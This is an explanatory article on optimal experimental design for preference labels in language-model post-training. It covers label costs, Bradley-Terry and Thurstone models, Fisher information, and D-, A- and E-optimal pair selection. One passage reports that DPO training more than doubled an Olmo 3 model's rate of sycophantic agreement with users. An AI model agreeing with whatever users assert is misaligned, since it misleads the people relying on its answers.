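# Optimal Experimental Design for Preference Labels in Language Model Post-Training

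## The labelling budget and the two models of a choice

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements before making them. An experimenter can make only a fixed number of measurements and has a model of how each result depends on some unknown quantities. The experimenter can often use the model to work out which measurements will give the most precise estimates of those quantities, and in what proportions to take them.

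Late in training, developers of large language models pay people, or run other models, to judge which of two texts is better. They can afford only a limited number of judgements, so they have to choose which pairs to have judged.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. Someone has to supply those answers, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct text. The next stage therefore uses comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point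 out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

Given a prompt, the model produces two or more responses, called completions. A person or another model then judges which of two completions is better. This judgement is a preference label. Developers can often do without labels when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, but they usually need them for advice or essays.

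There are two common ways to use the labels. The older one fits a reward model, which gives every completion a numerical score, and then applies reinforcement learning to make high-scoring completions more likely. Because the scores are imperfect, developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model. In symbols, they look for the policy π (the probabilities with which the model gives each completion y to a prompt x) that maximises

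J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π₀.

The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each completion a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model produces two completions equally often, their scores differ by one unit, and β is 0.5, this policy produces the higher-scoring completion exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

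Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Every language model therefore implies a set of rewards, and DPO adjusts the language model directly until its implied rewards fit the labels, with no separate reward model. For someone choosing pairs the two routes begin at the same place, with a statistical model fitted to labelled comparisons.

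### Eight completions and one label

The usual procedure is to generate a small number of completions per prompt and label either one pair or every pair. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating more completions and labelling only the most useful pairs, while keeping the labelling budget the same. In one experiment, they generated eight completions for each of 175 prompts. Eight completions make 28 pairs, so there were 4,900 candidate pairs, of which they labelled 175, one per prompt.

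Whether this makes sense depends on what labels cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey), Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

Much of the cost of human labels is reading time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) logged 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a plain choice between two long completions to a deliberately difficult prompt. Experts cost more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), an evaluation dataset, 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise judgements and were encouraged to spend no more than twenty minutes on each evaluation. The project valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where it recruited them, so a twenty-minute judgement would be worth about $42 or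 $333.

Industry-wide figures are much rougher. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing for that year's leading models. Their estimate covers all kinds of human data and compares labelling companies' revenue with the cost of final training runs only, so it is weak evidence about the cost of preference labels.

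Lambert describes a smaller labelling contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and a lot of waste in the early batches. A buyer on those terms has to choose pairs in bulk, mostly before seeing any labels, which Han and colleagues give as a reason for planning the whole set in advance.

Published datasets now range from tens of thousands of pairs to tens of millions, and the larger ones rely on machine labelling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators and required a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for code. Each pair received at least three judgements, for a total of over 120,000 preference labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combined that dataset with an earlier one and with constructed pairs to train a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had people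 verify a small core of labels, used those as examples for AI judges, and then screened public data at scale without human involvement.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes many preference pairs that were labelled without comparing the completions. A model with 32 billion parameters generated one completion, a model with 0.6 billion generated the other, and the larger model's completion counted as the better one.

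| Dataset | Size | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | three to five people per pair |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 pairs | people for about 50,000; the rest includes constructed pairs |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | 200,000 prompts | larger model assumed better |
| *Olmo 3*, chat model | 259,922 prompts | about half larger-model rule, half GPT judge |
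| Liu and colleagues (Skywork) | 26 million pairs, from 40 million | AI judges and reward models, guided by human labels |

In open recipes, AI judges and rules of thumb supply most of the preferences. Lambert considers the balance of human and AI labels at closed laboratories unknown, though he reports that the industry treats human data as a competitive advantage. As a rough rule, he describes human labels as noisy with little systematic bias, and AI labels as consistent but biased.

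Such a bias can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with whatever the user asserts, more than doubled after DPO. Training on the larger-model pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

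Choosing pairs carefully saves less money when the judge is cheap. An AI judge may cost no more than the completions it compares, in which case a developer might as well label all 28 pairs. But not all AI judges are cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studied a different labelling task, reports a cost per example of no more than about $0.0025 for a self-hosted model and about $0.36 for the commercial GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the cost of its crowdworkers.

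The choice of pairs can also matter when labels are nearly free. The Olmo team first updated its GPT-judged data by having stronger models write the completions, but the average benchmark score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 with the older data. Nearly all the completions were now good, and the team suspected that the pairs no longer had enough contrast. Adding completions from weak models and always rejecting the worst completion raised the average to 57.4.

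### Bradley-Terry and Thurstone

Two careful people can disagree about the same pair, so the theory treats a label as a random event. It also assumes that each completion has a true score, called its reward. The reward gap, Δ, is the first completion's reward minus the second's, and the win rate is the probability that the first completion wins. Both standard models assume that the win rate depends only on Δ, but they use different curves to relate the two.

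In the Bradley-Terry model the curve is logistic:

win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

If two completions score 2 and 1, the gap Δ is 1, and the first completion wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Its odds of winning are exp(Δ), so each one-point increase in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had proposed a different account in 1927. A judge forms an impression of each item, the impression equals the true score plus normally distributed noise, and the judge picks whichever impression is higher. The difference between two noisy impressions is itself normal. Measure rewards in units of that difference's standard deviation, and

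win rate = Φ(Δ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A gap of 1 now means a win rate of 0.84.

The 0.73 and 0.84 differ mostly because the two models use different units. If we shrink the Thurstone scale so that both models give 0.73 for the same pair, their predictions stay close over the middle of the range but diverge in the tails. For a pair with four times that gap, the worse completion wins 1.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone. Determining which model is right would require a great many labels on lopsided pairs.

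Most practitioners now use Bradley-Terry. The Skywork reward models of Liu and colleagues use its likelihood as their only training objective, and DPO uses it too. Methods built on Gaussian processes still use the normal curve, and they represent an unknown reward function by a normal distribution over its possible values. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches a version that divides the gap by a standard deviation combining the noise in the two impressions with the remaining uncertainty about the scores.

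Neither formula predicts the score of a completion that nobody has compared. To predict such scores, developers describe each completion by a feature vector φ(x, y), usually taken from the inside of a language model, and model the reward as a weighted sum of the features, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). The reward gap between two completions is then η · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)], where the bracketed term is the pair's difference vector. Estimating the weights η becomes ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the feature vector of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 entries, so a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would supply only about ten pairs for each weight.

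All of this supposes one true score per completion, shared by every annotator, and people do not always oblige.

### Scores without a zero point

Suppose three completions to a prompt have scores of 2, 1 and −1. Adding 100 to each score leaves every gap and every win rate unchanged, so no number of labels could distinguish the two sets of scores. The same is true for any constant, so comparisons identify only reward gaps. Doubling the scores, however, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the Bradley-Terry win rate from 0.73 to 0.88, which labels can detect.

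The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, since annotators compare completions of the same prompt. Their labels cannot be used to determine whether a good answer about chemistry deserves a higher score than a good poem. In a linear reward model, a feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both completions, so it cancels out of the difference vector and the labels cannot determine its weight.

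This ambiguity doesn't harm policy training, because a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every term in the best-policy formula by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. When each completion has its own free score, Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity by making the scores for each prompt sum to zero, so eight completions have seven unknowns.

### The allocation problem

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. In experimental design, a block is a group of items that a judge sees together, and it is incomplete when it contains only some of the items under study. A pair is the smallest block that allows a comparison, so the model was linked from the start to the question of which pairs to compare.

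For language models, Han and colleagues set the question up as follows. With m prompts and d completions for each, the candidate pool consists of m · d(d − 1)/2 unlabelled pairs. A design D assigns each pair a share of the labels, with shares that are never negative and sum to one. Random selection, the natural baseline, is the design with equal shares. The developer draws n pairs according to D, collects a label on each, and computes an estimate θ̂ of the unknown parameters θ, normally the value under which the observed labels are most probable. A loss function L expresses what the estimate is for. The task is to choose D so as to minimise

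E[ L(θ̂, θ) ]

where the average runs over the pairs drawn and the labels received.

Working with shares keeps the problem manageable. Picking one of 28 pairs for each of 175 prompts allows about 10²⁵³ selections, too many to search, but shares vary continuously, so a computer can improve them step by step. The expected loss is harder to deal with because it depends on θ, which nobody knows before the labels come in. A designer can predict the loss from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from a set of labels, but usually has to guess θ first.

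The choice of loss L depends on what the labels are for. A developer who will score many new completions with the same reward model may want accurate parameters, so L can be the squared error of θ̂. If the aim is correct rankings, L is the number of pairs that θ̂ puts in the wrong order. If the aim is a good trained policy, L is the amount by which its penalised reward J falls short of the best policy's.

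These purposes call for different labels. Suppose three completions have scores of 3, 0.1 and 0, are equally likely under the starting model, and β is 1. To rank them, annotators must determine which of the bottom two is better, and the better one wins only 52.5% of comparisons. It takes about 1,500 labels on that pair to reduce the 95% margin of error to 2.5 points, the gap between that win rate and a coin toss. The best policy produces the top completion 91% of the time, and swapping the scores of the other two lowers its penalised reward by only about 0.0005, so nearly all of those labels would barely improve the policy.

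In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the same kind of mismatch in ordinary practice, where developers train reward models to classify preferences correctly but then use them for a different goal, improving a policy. Tests of reward models can also disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in score from about 80 to above 90 on the popular benchmark RewardBench did not reliably bring better results on seven newer benchmarks.

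Han and colleagues also divide earlier design work by purpose in their review. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) chose pairs to learn rankings, while Scheid and colleagues (2024) chose them to learn a linear reward model. Han and colleagues use the trained policy's shortfall as their loss.

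## How much one comparison tells

A preference label has two possible values, so it supplies at most one bit. Some pairs still narrow down the reward weights η far more than others, and a designer can work out how much before anyone judges them. The usual measure is the Fisher information. Stanford's text justifies it with the Cramér-Rao bound, under which no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of the information. Doubling the information therefore halves this lower bound.

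### From win rate to information

Take a single pair with an unknown reward gap Δ and win rate p. Let Y be 1 if the first completion wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is

ℓ(Δ) = Y · log p + (1 − Y) · log(1 − p)

The Fisher information is the variance of the slope of this function. Differentiating with respect to Δ gives

dℓ/dΔ = p′ · (Y − p) / [p(1 − p)]

where p′ is the rate at which the win rate rises with the gap. Since Y has variance p(1 − p), the variance of the slope is

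information about Δ = (p′)² / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator is large where the win-rate curve is steep, because a small change in the gap there noticeably shifts the win rate. The denominator is the noise in a single yes-or-no answer. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives this formula for any response curve and works it out for both curves used here.

In the Bradley-Terry model the slope p′ is itself p(1 − p), so one factor cancels and the information is p(1 − p). In the Thurstone model the slope is the normal density φ(Δ) (a function of one number, not to be confused with the feature vector φ(x, y)), and the information is

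φ(Δ)² / [Φ(Δ)(1 − Φ(Δ))]

A reward model estimates the weights η, and the gap follows from them. If z is the pair's difference vector, then Δ = η · z, and each derivative with respect to η picks up a factor of z. The information about η is therefore a matrix,

I(η) = w(Δ) · z zᵀ

where w(Δ) is the expression just derived for whichever model applies. The outer product z zᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢ times zⱼ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the Bradley-Terry version to choose pairs for reward models, and Stanford's text shows that the same matrix arises for DPO if the log-probabilities are linear in the features. The weight w depends on how close the contest is, while z zᵀ depends on which features differ between the completions and by how much.

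### The two weights compared

| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry win rate | Bradley-Terry weight | Thurstone weight | Thurstone weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.637 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.581 | 0.241 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.439 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.0006 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | under 0.0001 | 0.004 |

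Both weights are highest at a tie, where Bradley-Terry gives 1/4 and Thurstone gives 2/π. Stretching the Thurstone scale by a factor of about 1.60 removes the difference in units. The two win-rate curves are then equally steep at a tie, and both weights peak at 0.25, as the last column shows.

On this common scale, the weights differ by about 10% at a gap of 1, and the Thurstone weight is 38% higher at a gap of 3. The curves cross near 4.2, and beyond that the Thurstone weight falls much faster because normal noise makes an upset extremely rare. But by then both weights are below 6% of their peak, so the choice of curve matters little to a designer who avoids very lopsided pairs.

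### Why the closest pairs are not always best

Both weights peak at a tie, but the information in a label also depends on the difference vector, so a pair is not necessarily informative just because its completions seem close in quality. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that two identical completions are a perfect tie, yet the label carries no information because their difference vector is zero.

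Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, the number of correct citations, and each citation is worth 0.8 points. The developer doesn't know the 0.8 and wants to estimate it. Under Bradley-Terry, one label carries this much information:

| Difference in citations | Reward gap | Win rate | Weight p(1 − p) | Information about a citation's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
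| 1 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.214 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.140 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.038 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 99% | 0.008 | 0.29 |

A longer difference vector gives the label more leverage, meaning that the same error in η produces a larger error in the gap. It also widens the gap, which lowers the weight. Leverage grows with the square of the difference, so at first its growth far outweighs the drop in weight. A label on a pair that differs by three citations is worth about 3.2 labels on a pair that differs by one, even though its weight is only about a third as large.

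To find the best gap in general, write the information as z²p(1 − p). With one feature z = Δ/η, and η is fixed, so the task is to maximise Δ²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 2/Δ + 1 − 2p = 0. Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(Δ/2), this becomes

Δ · tanh(Δ/2) = 2

The solution is Δ ≈ 2.40, a win rate of about 92%. The same calculation for Thurstone gives Δ ≈ 1.58, a win rate of about 94%. On the common scale, the Thurstone gap is 2.51, close to the Bradley-Terry value. The peak is fairly flat. Under Bradley-Terry, any win rate from 81% to 97% gives at least three quarters of the maximum information.

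*A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (Idais, 2019) gives an equivalent equation for a logistic model with two features and no constant term. When its result is applied to pairs in which one completion is at least as good as the other on both features, the best design gives half the labels to pairs that differ only in the first feature and half to pairs that differ only in the second. Each pair has a gap of 2.40.

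The answer changes when completions share no features and each has its own score. The difference vector then has a 1 for the first completion, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Its length is the same for every pair, so a wider gap adds no leverage, and a label is most informative when the two scores are tied. Stanford's text derives a similar rule for educational testing, where the most informative question for a student is one the student has an even chance of answering correctly.

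Reward models for text have thousands of features, and with more than one feature, a long difference vector need not mean a large reward gap. In an example from Atkinson and Woods, two features have equal weight, and the win rate stays at 50% however far they move in opposite directions by equal amounts. For instance, one completion might be much more thorough and the other much easier to read. Such a pair has both the maximum weight and high leverage.

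A dataset of only exact ties would still be a poor one. Every win rate would be 50% under both the true weights η and −η, so we could not tell from the labels whether thoroughness is good or bad. We also could not estimate the overall scale of the rewards. Each comparison's information about that scale is Δ²p(1 − p), as in the one-feature case, so pairs with a win rate near 92% are best for estimating it, however many features there are.

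*Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) calculates how these considerations balance under a Thurstone model. Each option has one numerical attribute, such as price, and several attributes with only two levels. The designer can make the price difference as large as they like. A larger difference gives more leverage on the price coefficient but lowers the weight of the label, which makes every other estimate less precise. Under the paper's criterion, D-optimality, the best win rate is 87% with one two-level attribute, 69% with ten and 57% with a hundred. Extending the paper's formula to 4,095 such attributes gives about 51%.

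Developers can't set the entries of an embedding one at a time, so the 51% is only a rough guide. It suggests that in a large feature space the best pairs are often close in reward but very different in content. Shen and colleagues similarly recommend pairs with moderate reward gaps and varied difference vectors. High-contrast pairs like those the Olmo team used can still train a policy well, for reasons this calculation doesn't cover.

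### What the calculation presumes

The inverse of the information matrix approximates the covariance of the estimates only when there are many labels. With few labels, there may be no estimate. Suppose a developer collects ten labels on the supposedly ideal pair, with a 92% win rate. The better completion has a 42% chance of winning all ten, compared with only 4% at a win rate of 73%. If it does win all ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated weight grows, so no finite value maximises it.

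Statisticians call this problem separation, and Park (2019) investigated alternative designs to reduce it in small experiments. Another remedy is to add a prior. Shen and colleagues describe a version that adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the information matrix, as if earlier evidence had shown every weight to be near zero.

The weight of a label depends on the gap, so the designer also has to start from a guess at η. A design computed from that guess is locally optimal, meaning it is best only if the guess is right.

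A bad guess at the slope can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Atkinson and Woods study a logistic model with one slope and a constant (in a paired comparison, the constant would be a preference for whichever completion comes first). If the designer assumes a slope of 0.5 and the true slope is 2, the design is only 6% efficient, so it needs about 17 times as many labels as the best design. If the designer assumes 2 and the true slope is 0.5, the design is 42% efficient and needs about 2.4 times as many. Underestimating the slope is worse because the designer then chooses pairs so lopsided that nearly every result is predictable. A designer who is unsure should therefore favour closer pairs, and Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping win rates between roughly 15% and 85%.

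*On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) shows that for certain gamma models, which describe positive quantities such as waiting times, one design is best at every admissible parameter value. For yes-or-no labels, however, the best design generally depends on the parameters.

A developer who knows nothing about η can start by assuming that all rewards are equal. Every pair then has the same weight, 0.25, and only the difference vectors matter. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) uses this simplification for options described by two-level attributes. The best pairs for estimating the separate effect of each attribute differ in every attribute, while the best pairs for estimating the joint effects of two attributes differ in only about half. When the options in a pair differ in both attributes, the product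 of those attributes is the same for each option and cancels out of the difference vector.

Finally, both formulas depend on the assumption that the judge's noise is the same for every pair, which is doubtful for long texts. Graßhoff and colleagues also consider a model in which noise arises only from the attributes on which two options differ. A pair that differs in four attributes then has four times the noise variance of a pair that differs in one. When all rewards are equal, the extra noise exactly cancels the extra leverage, and designs built from pairs that differ in one attribute are as good as those built from pairs that differ in all of them.

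Annotators' attention can also vary between pairs. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) multiplies the reward gap by a number *a* that represents how much of the relevant difference the annotator notices. If *a* is known, a label's information about the true gap is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). If *a* is zero, either response is equally likely to be chosen, and an even split of votes reveals nothing about the gap. Xing's example of a hard case is a fluent but subtly misleading answer. Its flaw may matter a great deal, but if annotators miss it, the pair looks like a near-tie.

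Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which completion is better. When the completions differ by 0.1 and the chance of error must be at most 5%, the minimum is 325 labels at full attention (a = 1) and about 1,300 at half attention. Repeating the comparison cannot show whether a split is nearly even because the gap is small or because attention is low, since the labels determine only the product of a and the gap. A rule that sends annotators every pair with an even split could therefore spend much of its budget on pairs they cannot judge. Random annotator mistakes also reduce the information from each label, especially for pairs with a lopsided split.

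### Adding labels together

If labels are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so their log-likelihoods add, and so does their information. For a design that gives pair i a share Dᵢ of n labels, the total is

M = n · Σ Dᵢ · w(Δᵢ) · zᵢ zᵢᵀ

Two independent labels on one pair contribute twice as much information as one. But both contributions are multiples of the same matrix z zᵀ, so they improve the estimate of only one combination of the weights, η · z. A change in η that keeps η · z the same does not affect that pair's win rate, so repeated labels on the pair cannot detect it.

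With 4,096 features, 175 labels can inform at most 175 independent directions, so at least 3,921 directions get information only from a prior. Labelling the same pair again uses one of the 175 labels without adding a direction. The repeated judgements in HelpSteer3-Preference help catch mistakes, but by this formula they add no information about directions that the first judgements of each pair didn't cover.

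The loss from repetition shows up even when a prior makes every direction estimable. In Stanford's text, a new label raises the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix by

log(1 + w · zᵀΣz)

where Σ is the current covariance of the weights. Suppose there are two features, each weight has a prior variance of 4, and all pairs are ties under Bradley-Terry. A first label on a pair that differs by one unit in the first feature adds log 2, or 0.69, and reduces the variance of that weight from 4 to 2. A second label on the same pair adds 0.41 and a third adds 0.29. Moving the second label to a pair that differs by one unit in the other feature would add the full 0.69 again.

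## Choosing between D-, A- and E-optimality

Two information matrices often have no natural order. One set of labels may give a precise estimate of the reward weight on thoroughness but an imprecise estimate of the weight on tone, while another set does the reverse. To rank designs, a developer has to reduce each matrix to a single number, and statisticians have several standard ways to do this.

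With enough labels, the weights that remain plausible fill an ellipsoid around the estimate. Each axis lies along an eigenvector of the information matrix M, and its length is proportional to one over the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue therefore means a short axis and a well-estimated combination of weights.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, the product of its eigenvalues, and so minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. Doubling the information in one direction exactly makes up for halving it in another. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of the variances of the estimates, so one badly estimated direction can dominate the total. An E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, which minimises the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*,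 explain the letters as standing for "determinant", "average" and "extreme".

A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance among the candidate pairs. For a pair with difference vector z, the prediction is the estimated reward gap, and its variance is zᵀM⁻¹z.

*Optimal designs for treatment comparisons represented by graphs* (Rosa, 2018) gives a formula from the statistician Jack Kiefer that expresses D, A and E as averages of the eigenvalues. D uses the geometric mean, A the harmonic mean and E the minimum. A gives small eigenvalues more weight than D does, and E depends only on the smallest.

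### Twelve labels on four completions

Suppose a prompt has four completions of equal reward and the budget is 12 labels. Every label then has a Bradley-Terry weight of 0.25. The scores sum to zero, which leaves three unknowns and three non-zero eigenvalues of the information matrix.

If annotators compare each of the six pairs twice, each completion appears in six labels. The diagonal entries of M are 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, the off-diagonal entries are −2 × 0.25 = −0.5, and the three non-zero eigenvalues are all 2. The table compares this design with a cycle (1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-1), a star (completion 1 against each of the others) and a path (1-2, 2-3, 3-4).

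| Design | Labels per pair | Non-zero eigenvalues | D: determinant | A: trace of inverse | E: smallest eigenvalue | G: largest gap variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cycle | 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 6.75 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Star | 4 | 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Path | 4 | 0.59, 2, 3.41 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 3 |

Higher values are better for D and E, and lower values are better for A and G. The balanced design scores best on every criterion, as balanced designs generally do when the budget allows one.

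The star and the path tie on D because their ellipsoids have the same volume, but the path's is more stretched. In the path, the estimated gap between completions 1 and 4 is the sum of three separately estimated gaps, so their errors add up too. In the star, any two completions are at most two comparisons apart.

Information grows in proportion to the number of labels, so we can convert these differences into labels. This is how many labels each design needs to match 12 labels spread over all six pairs:

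| Design | By D | By A | By E | By G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 12.7 | 13.3 | 16 | 16 |
| Star | 15.1 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Path | 15.1 | 20 | 41 | 36 |

The choice of criterion can matter more than the choice of design. The path needs 26% more labels than the balanced design to match it on the D-criterion, but more than three times as many to match it on the E-criterion.

Twelve labels are too few for these variances to be accurate. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite a 1957 condition that estimates are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every completion to every other. In the star and the path, this condition fails if the labels for any pair are unanimous, which happens about one time in three with four labels per pair. Multiplying every count by 100 almost eliminates the problem and leaves the ratios between designs unchanged.

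### The equivalence theorem

It is easy to compute the determinant of a given design, but much harder to know whether some other design would have a larger one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, found a simple check. For each candidate pair i, compute

dᵢ = n · wᵢ · zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ

where n is the number of labels and wᵢ is the weight of a label on that pair. Under Bradley-Terry, dᵢ/n is the variance of the pair's predicted win rate divided by the variance of a single label. If there are k unknown parameters, the following statements about a design are equivalent:

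- It maximises the determinant of M.
- It minimises the largest dᵢ among the candidates.
- Its largest dᵢ equals k.

The average of dᵢ over the design, weighting each pair by its share of the labels, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is k. The largest dᵢ therefore can't be below k. Moving a small share of the labels to pair i changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate of dᵢ − k, so if no candidate has dᵢ above k, no small change increases it. Because the logarithm of the determinant is concave in the shares, a design that no small change can improve is D-optimal.

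In the four-completion example, k is 3 and dᵢ is 12 × 0.25 = 3 times the gap variance. When all six pairs are compared twice, every gap variance is 1, so every dᵢ is 3 and the design is D-optimal. In the cycle, dᵢ is 3 for the four labelled pairs but 4 for the two unlabelled pairs. The largest dᵢ is 6 in the star and 9 in the path, where it occurs for the pair formed by the two end completions. The labelled pairs have a dᵢ of 3 in all four designs, so a developer who checked only those pairs could not tell which design is D-optimal.

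A failed check also shows which pairs to add and gives a lower bound on the design's efficiency. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, a design's D-efficiency is at least k divided by its largest dᵢ. For the cycle, this bound is 75%, and the actual efficiency is 94%.

The check takes one calculation per candidate, however many possible designs there are. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) aims to limit the largest prediction variance, which is difficult to minimise directly, so it uses the theorem and computes a D-optimal design instead.

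Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the theorem for measurements with constant noise. It carries over to preference labels if we multiply each difference vector by the square root of its label's weight, though the check can then show only that a design is locally optimal. When rewards differ, D-optimality matches a weighted form of G-optimality in which lopsided pairs count for less, so another design may have a smaller worst gap variance. The theorem applies to shares of the labels, which in practice must be rounded to whole labels. Kiefer and Wolfowitz show that the loss from rounding shrinks in proportion to one over the number of labels.

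### Reading a design as a graph

When each completion has its own free score, we can draw a design as a graph, with a point for each completion and a line for each label. If the rewards are equal, M is a quarter of the graph's Laplacian. Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the number of lines at a point, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of lines between two points. All three criteria can be interpreted in terms of this graph.

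The determinant used in D-optimality is proportional to the number of spanning trees, by a nineteenth-century theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff's. A spanning tree is a set of lines just large enough to connect all the points, which here means three labels. There are 128 spanning trees when annotators compare all six pairs twice, 108 in the cycle, and 64 in both the star and the path. Dividing these counts by 16 gives the determinants in the table. A design therefore scores higher on D when it has more alternative ways to connect the completions, regardless of how long the connections are.

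The A-criterion is proportional to the sum of the variances of the estimated reward gaps over all pairs, and each variance can be computed as an electrical resistance. If each label is a 4-ohm resistor, where 4 is the reciprocal of the label's weight, the variance of a reward gap equals the effective resistance between the two completions. Repeated labels on the same pair act as resistors in parallel and reduce the variance, while a chain of comparisons acts as resistors in series and increases it. Over the six pairs, the resistances sum to 6 for the balanced design, 6.67 for the cycle, 9 for the star and 10 for the path, which is four times the trace in the table in each case.

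The electrical analogy also holds when rewards differ, with each label having a resistance of 1/w. Han, Luo and Xu prove that, in a large and sufficiently well-connected graph, the error in an estimated reward gap is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance.

E measures how hard the graph is to cut in two. Graph theorists call the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian the algebraic connectivity. Bailey and Cameron show that this eigenvalue is at most c(1/a + 1/b) if only c labels connect one group of a completions to the remaining b completions. Suppose two language models each write eight completions, and only one label compares completions across the two models. The smallest eigenvalue of M is then at most 0.0625, however many labels compare completions from the same model.

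In *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) found such a bottleneck in American college football, where teams play mostly within their own conference. They used E-optimality to propose more informative schedules with the same number of games, and recommended more games between conferences. In a dataset of film ratings, adding a small number of comparisons chosen this way considerably increased the information about the ranking, while adding the same number at random barely changed it.

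No gap variance can exceed 2 divided by the smallest eigenvalue, but the variance for a particular pair can be much lower than this bound. Suppose annotators compare each of 14 completions equally often with each of two reference completions. The gap between the two references then has one seventh the variance of the gap between any two of the 14. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) similarly argues that most earlier error bounds based on this eigenvalue give the wrong rates, while bounds based on effective resistance give the right ones.

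Each prompt has its own graph. If a reward model shares features across prompts, a label on one prompt also informs predictions on another. The three criteria still apply, but M is no longer the Laplacian of a graph of completions.

### When comparisons are scarce

The criteria mostly agree when there are enough comparisons. Bailey and Cameron ranked designs for eight items and 12 comparisons, with every item compared three times. The A- and D-optimality rankings differed slightly, but the same designs came first and second in both.

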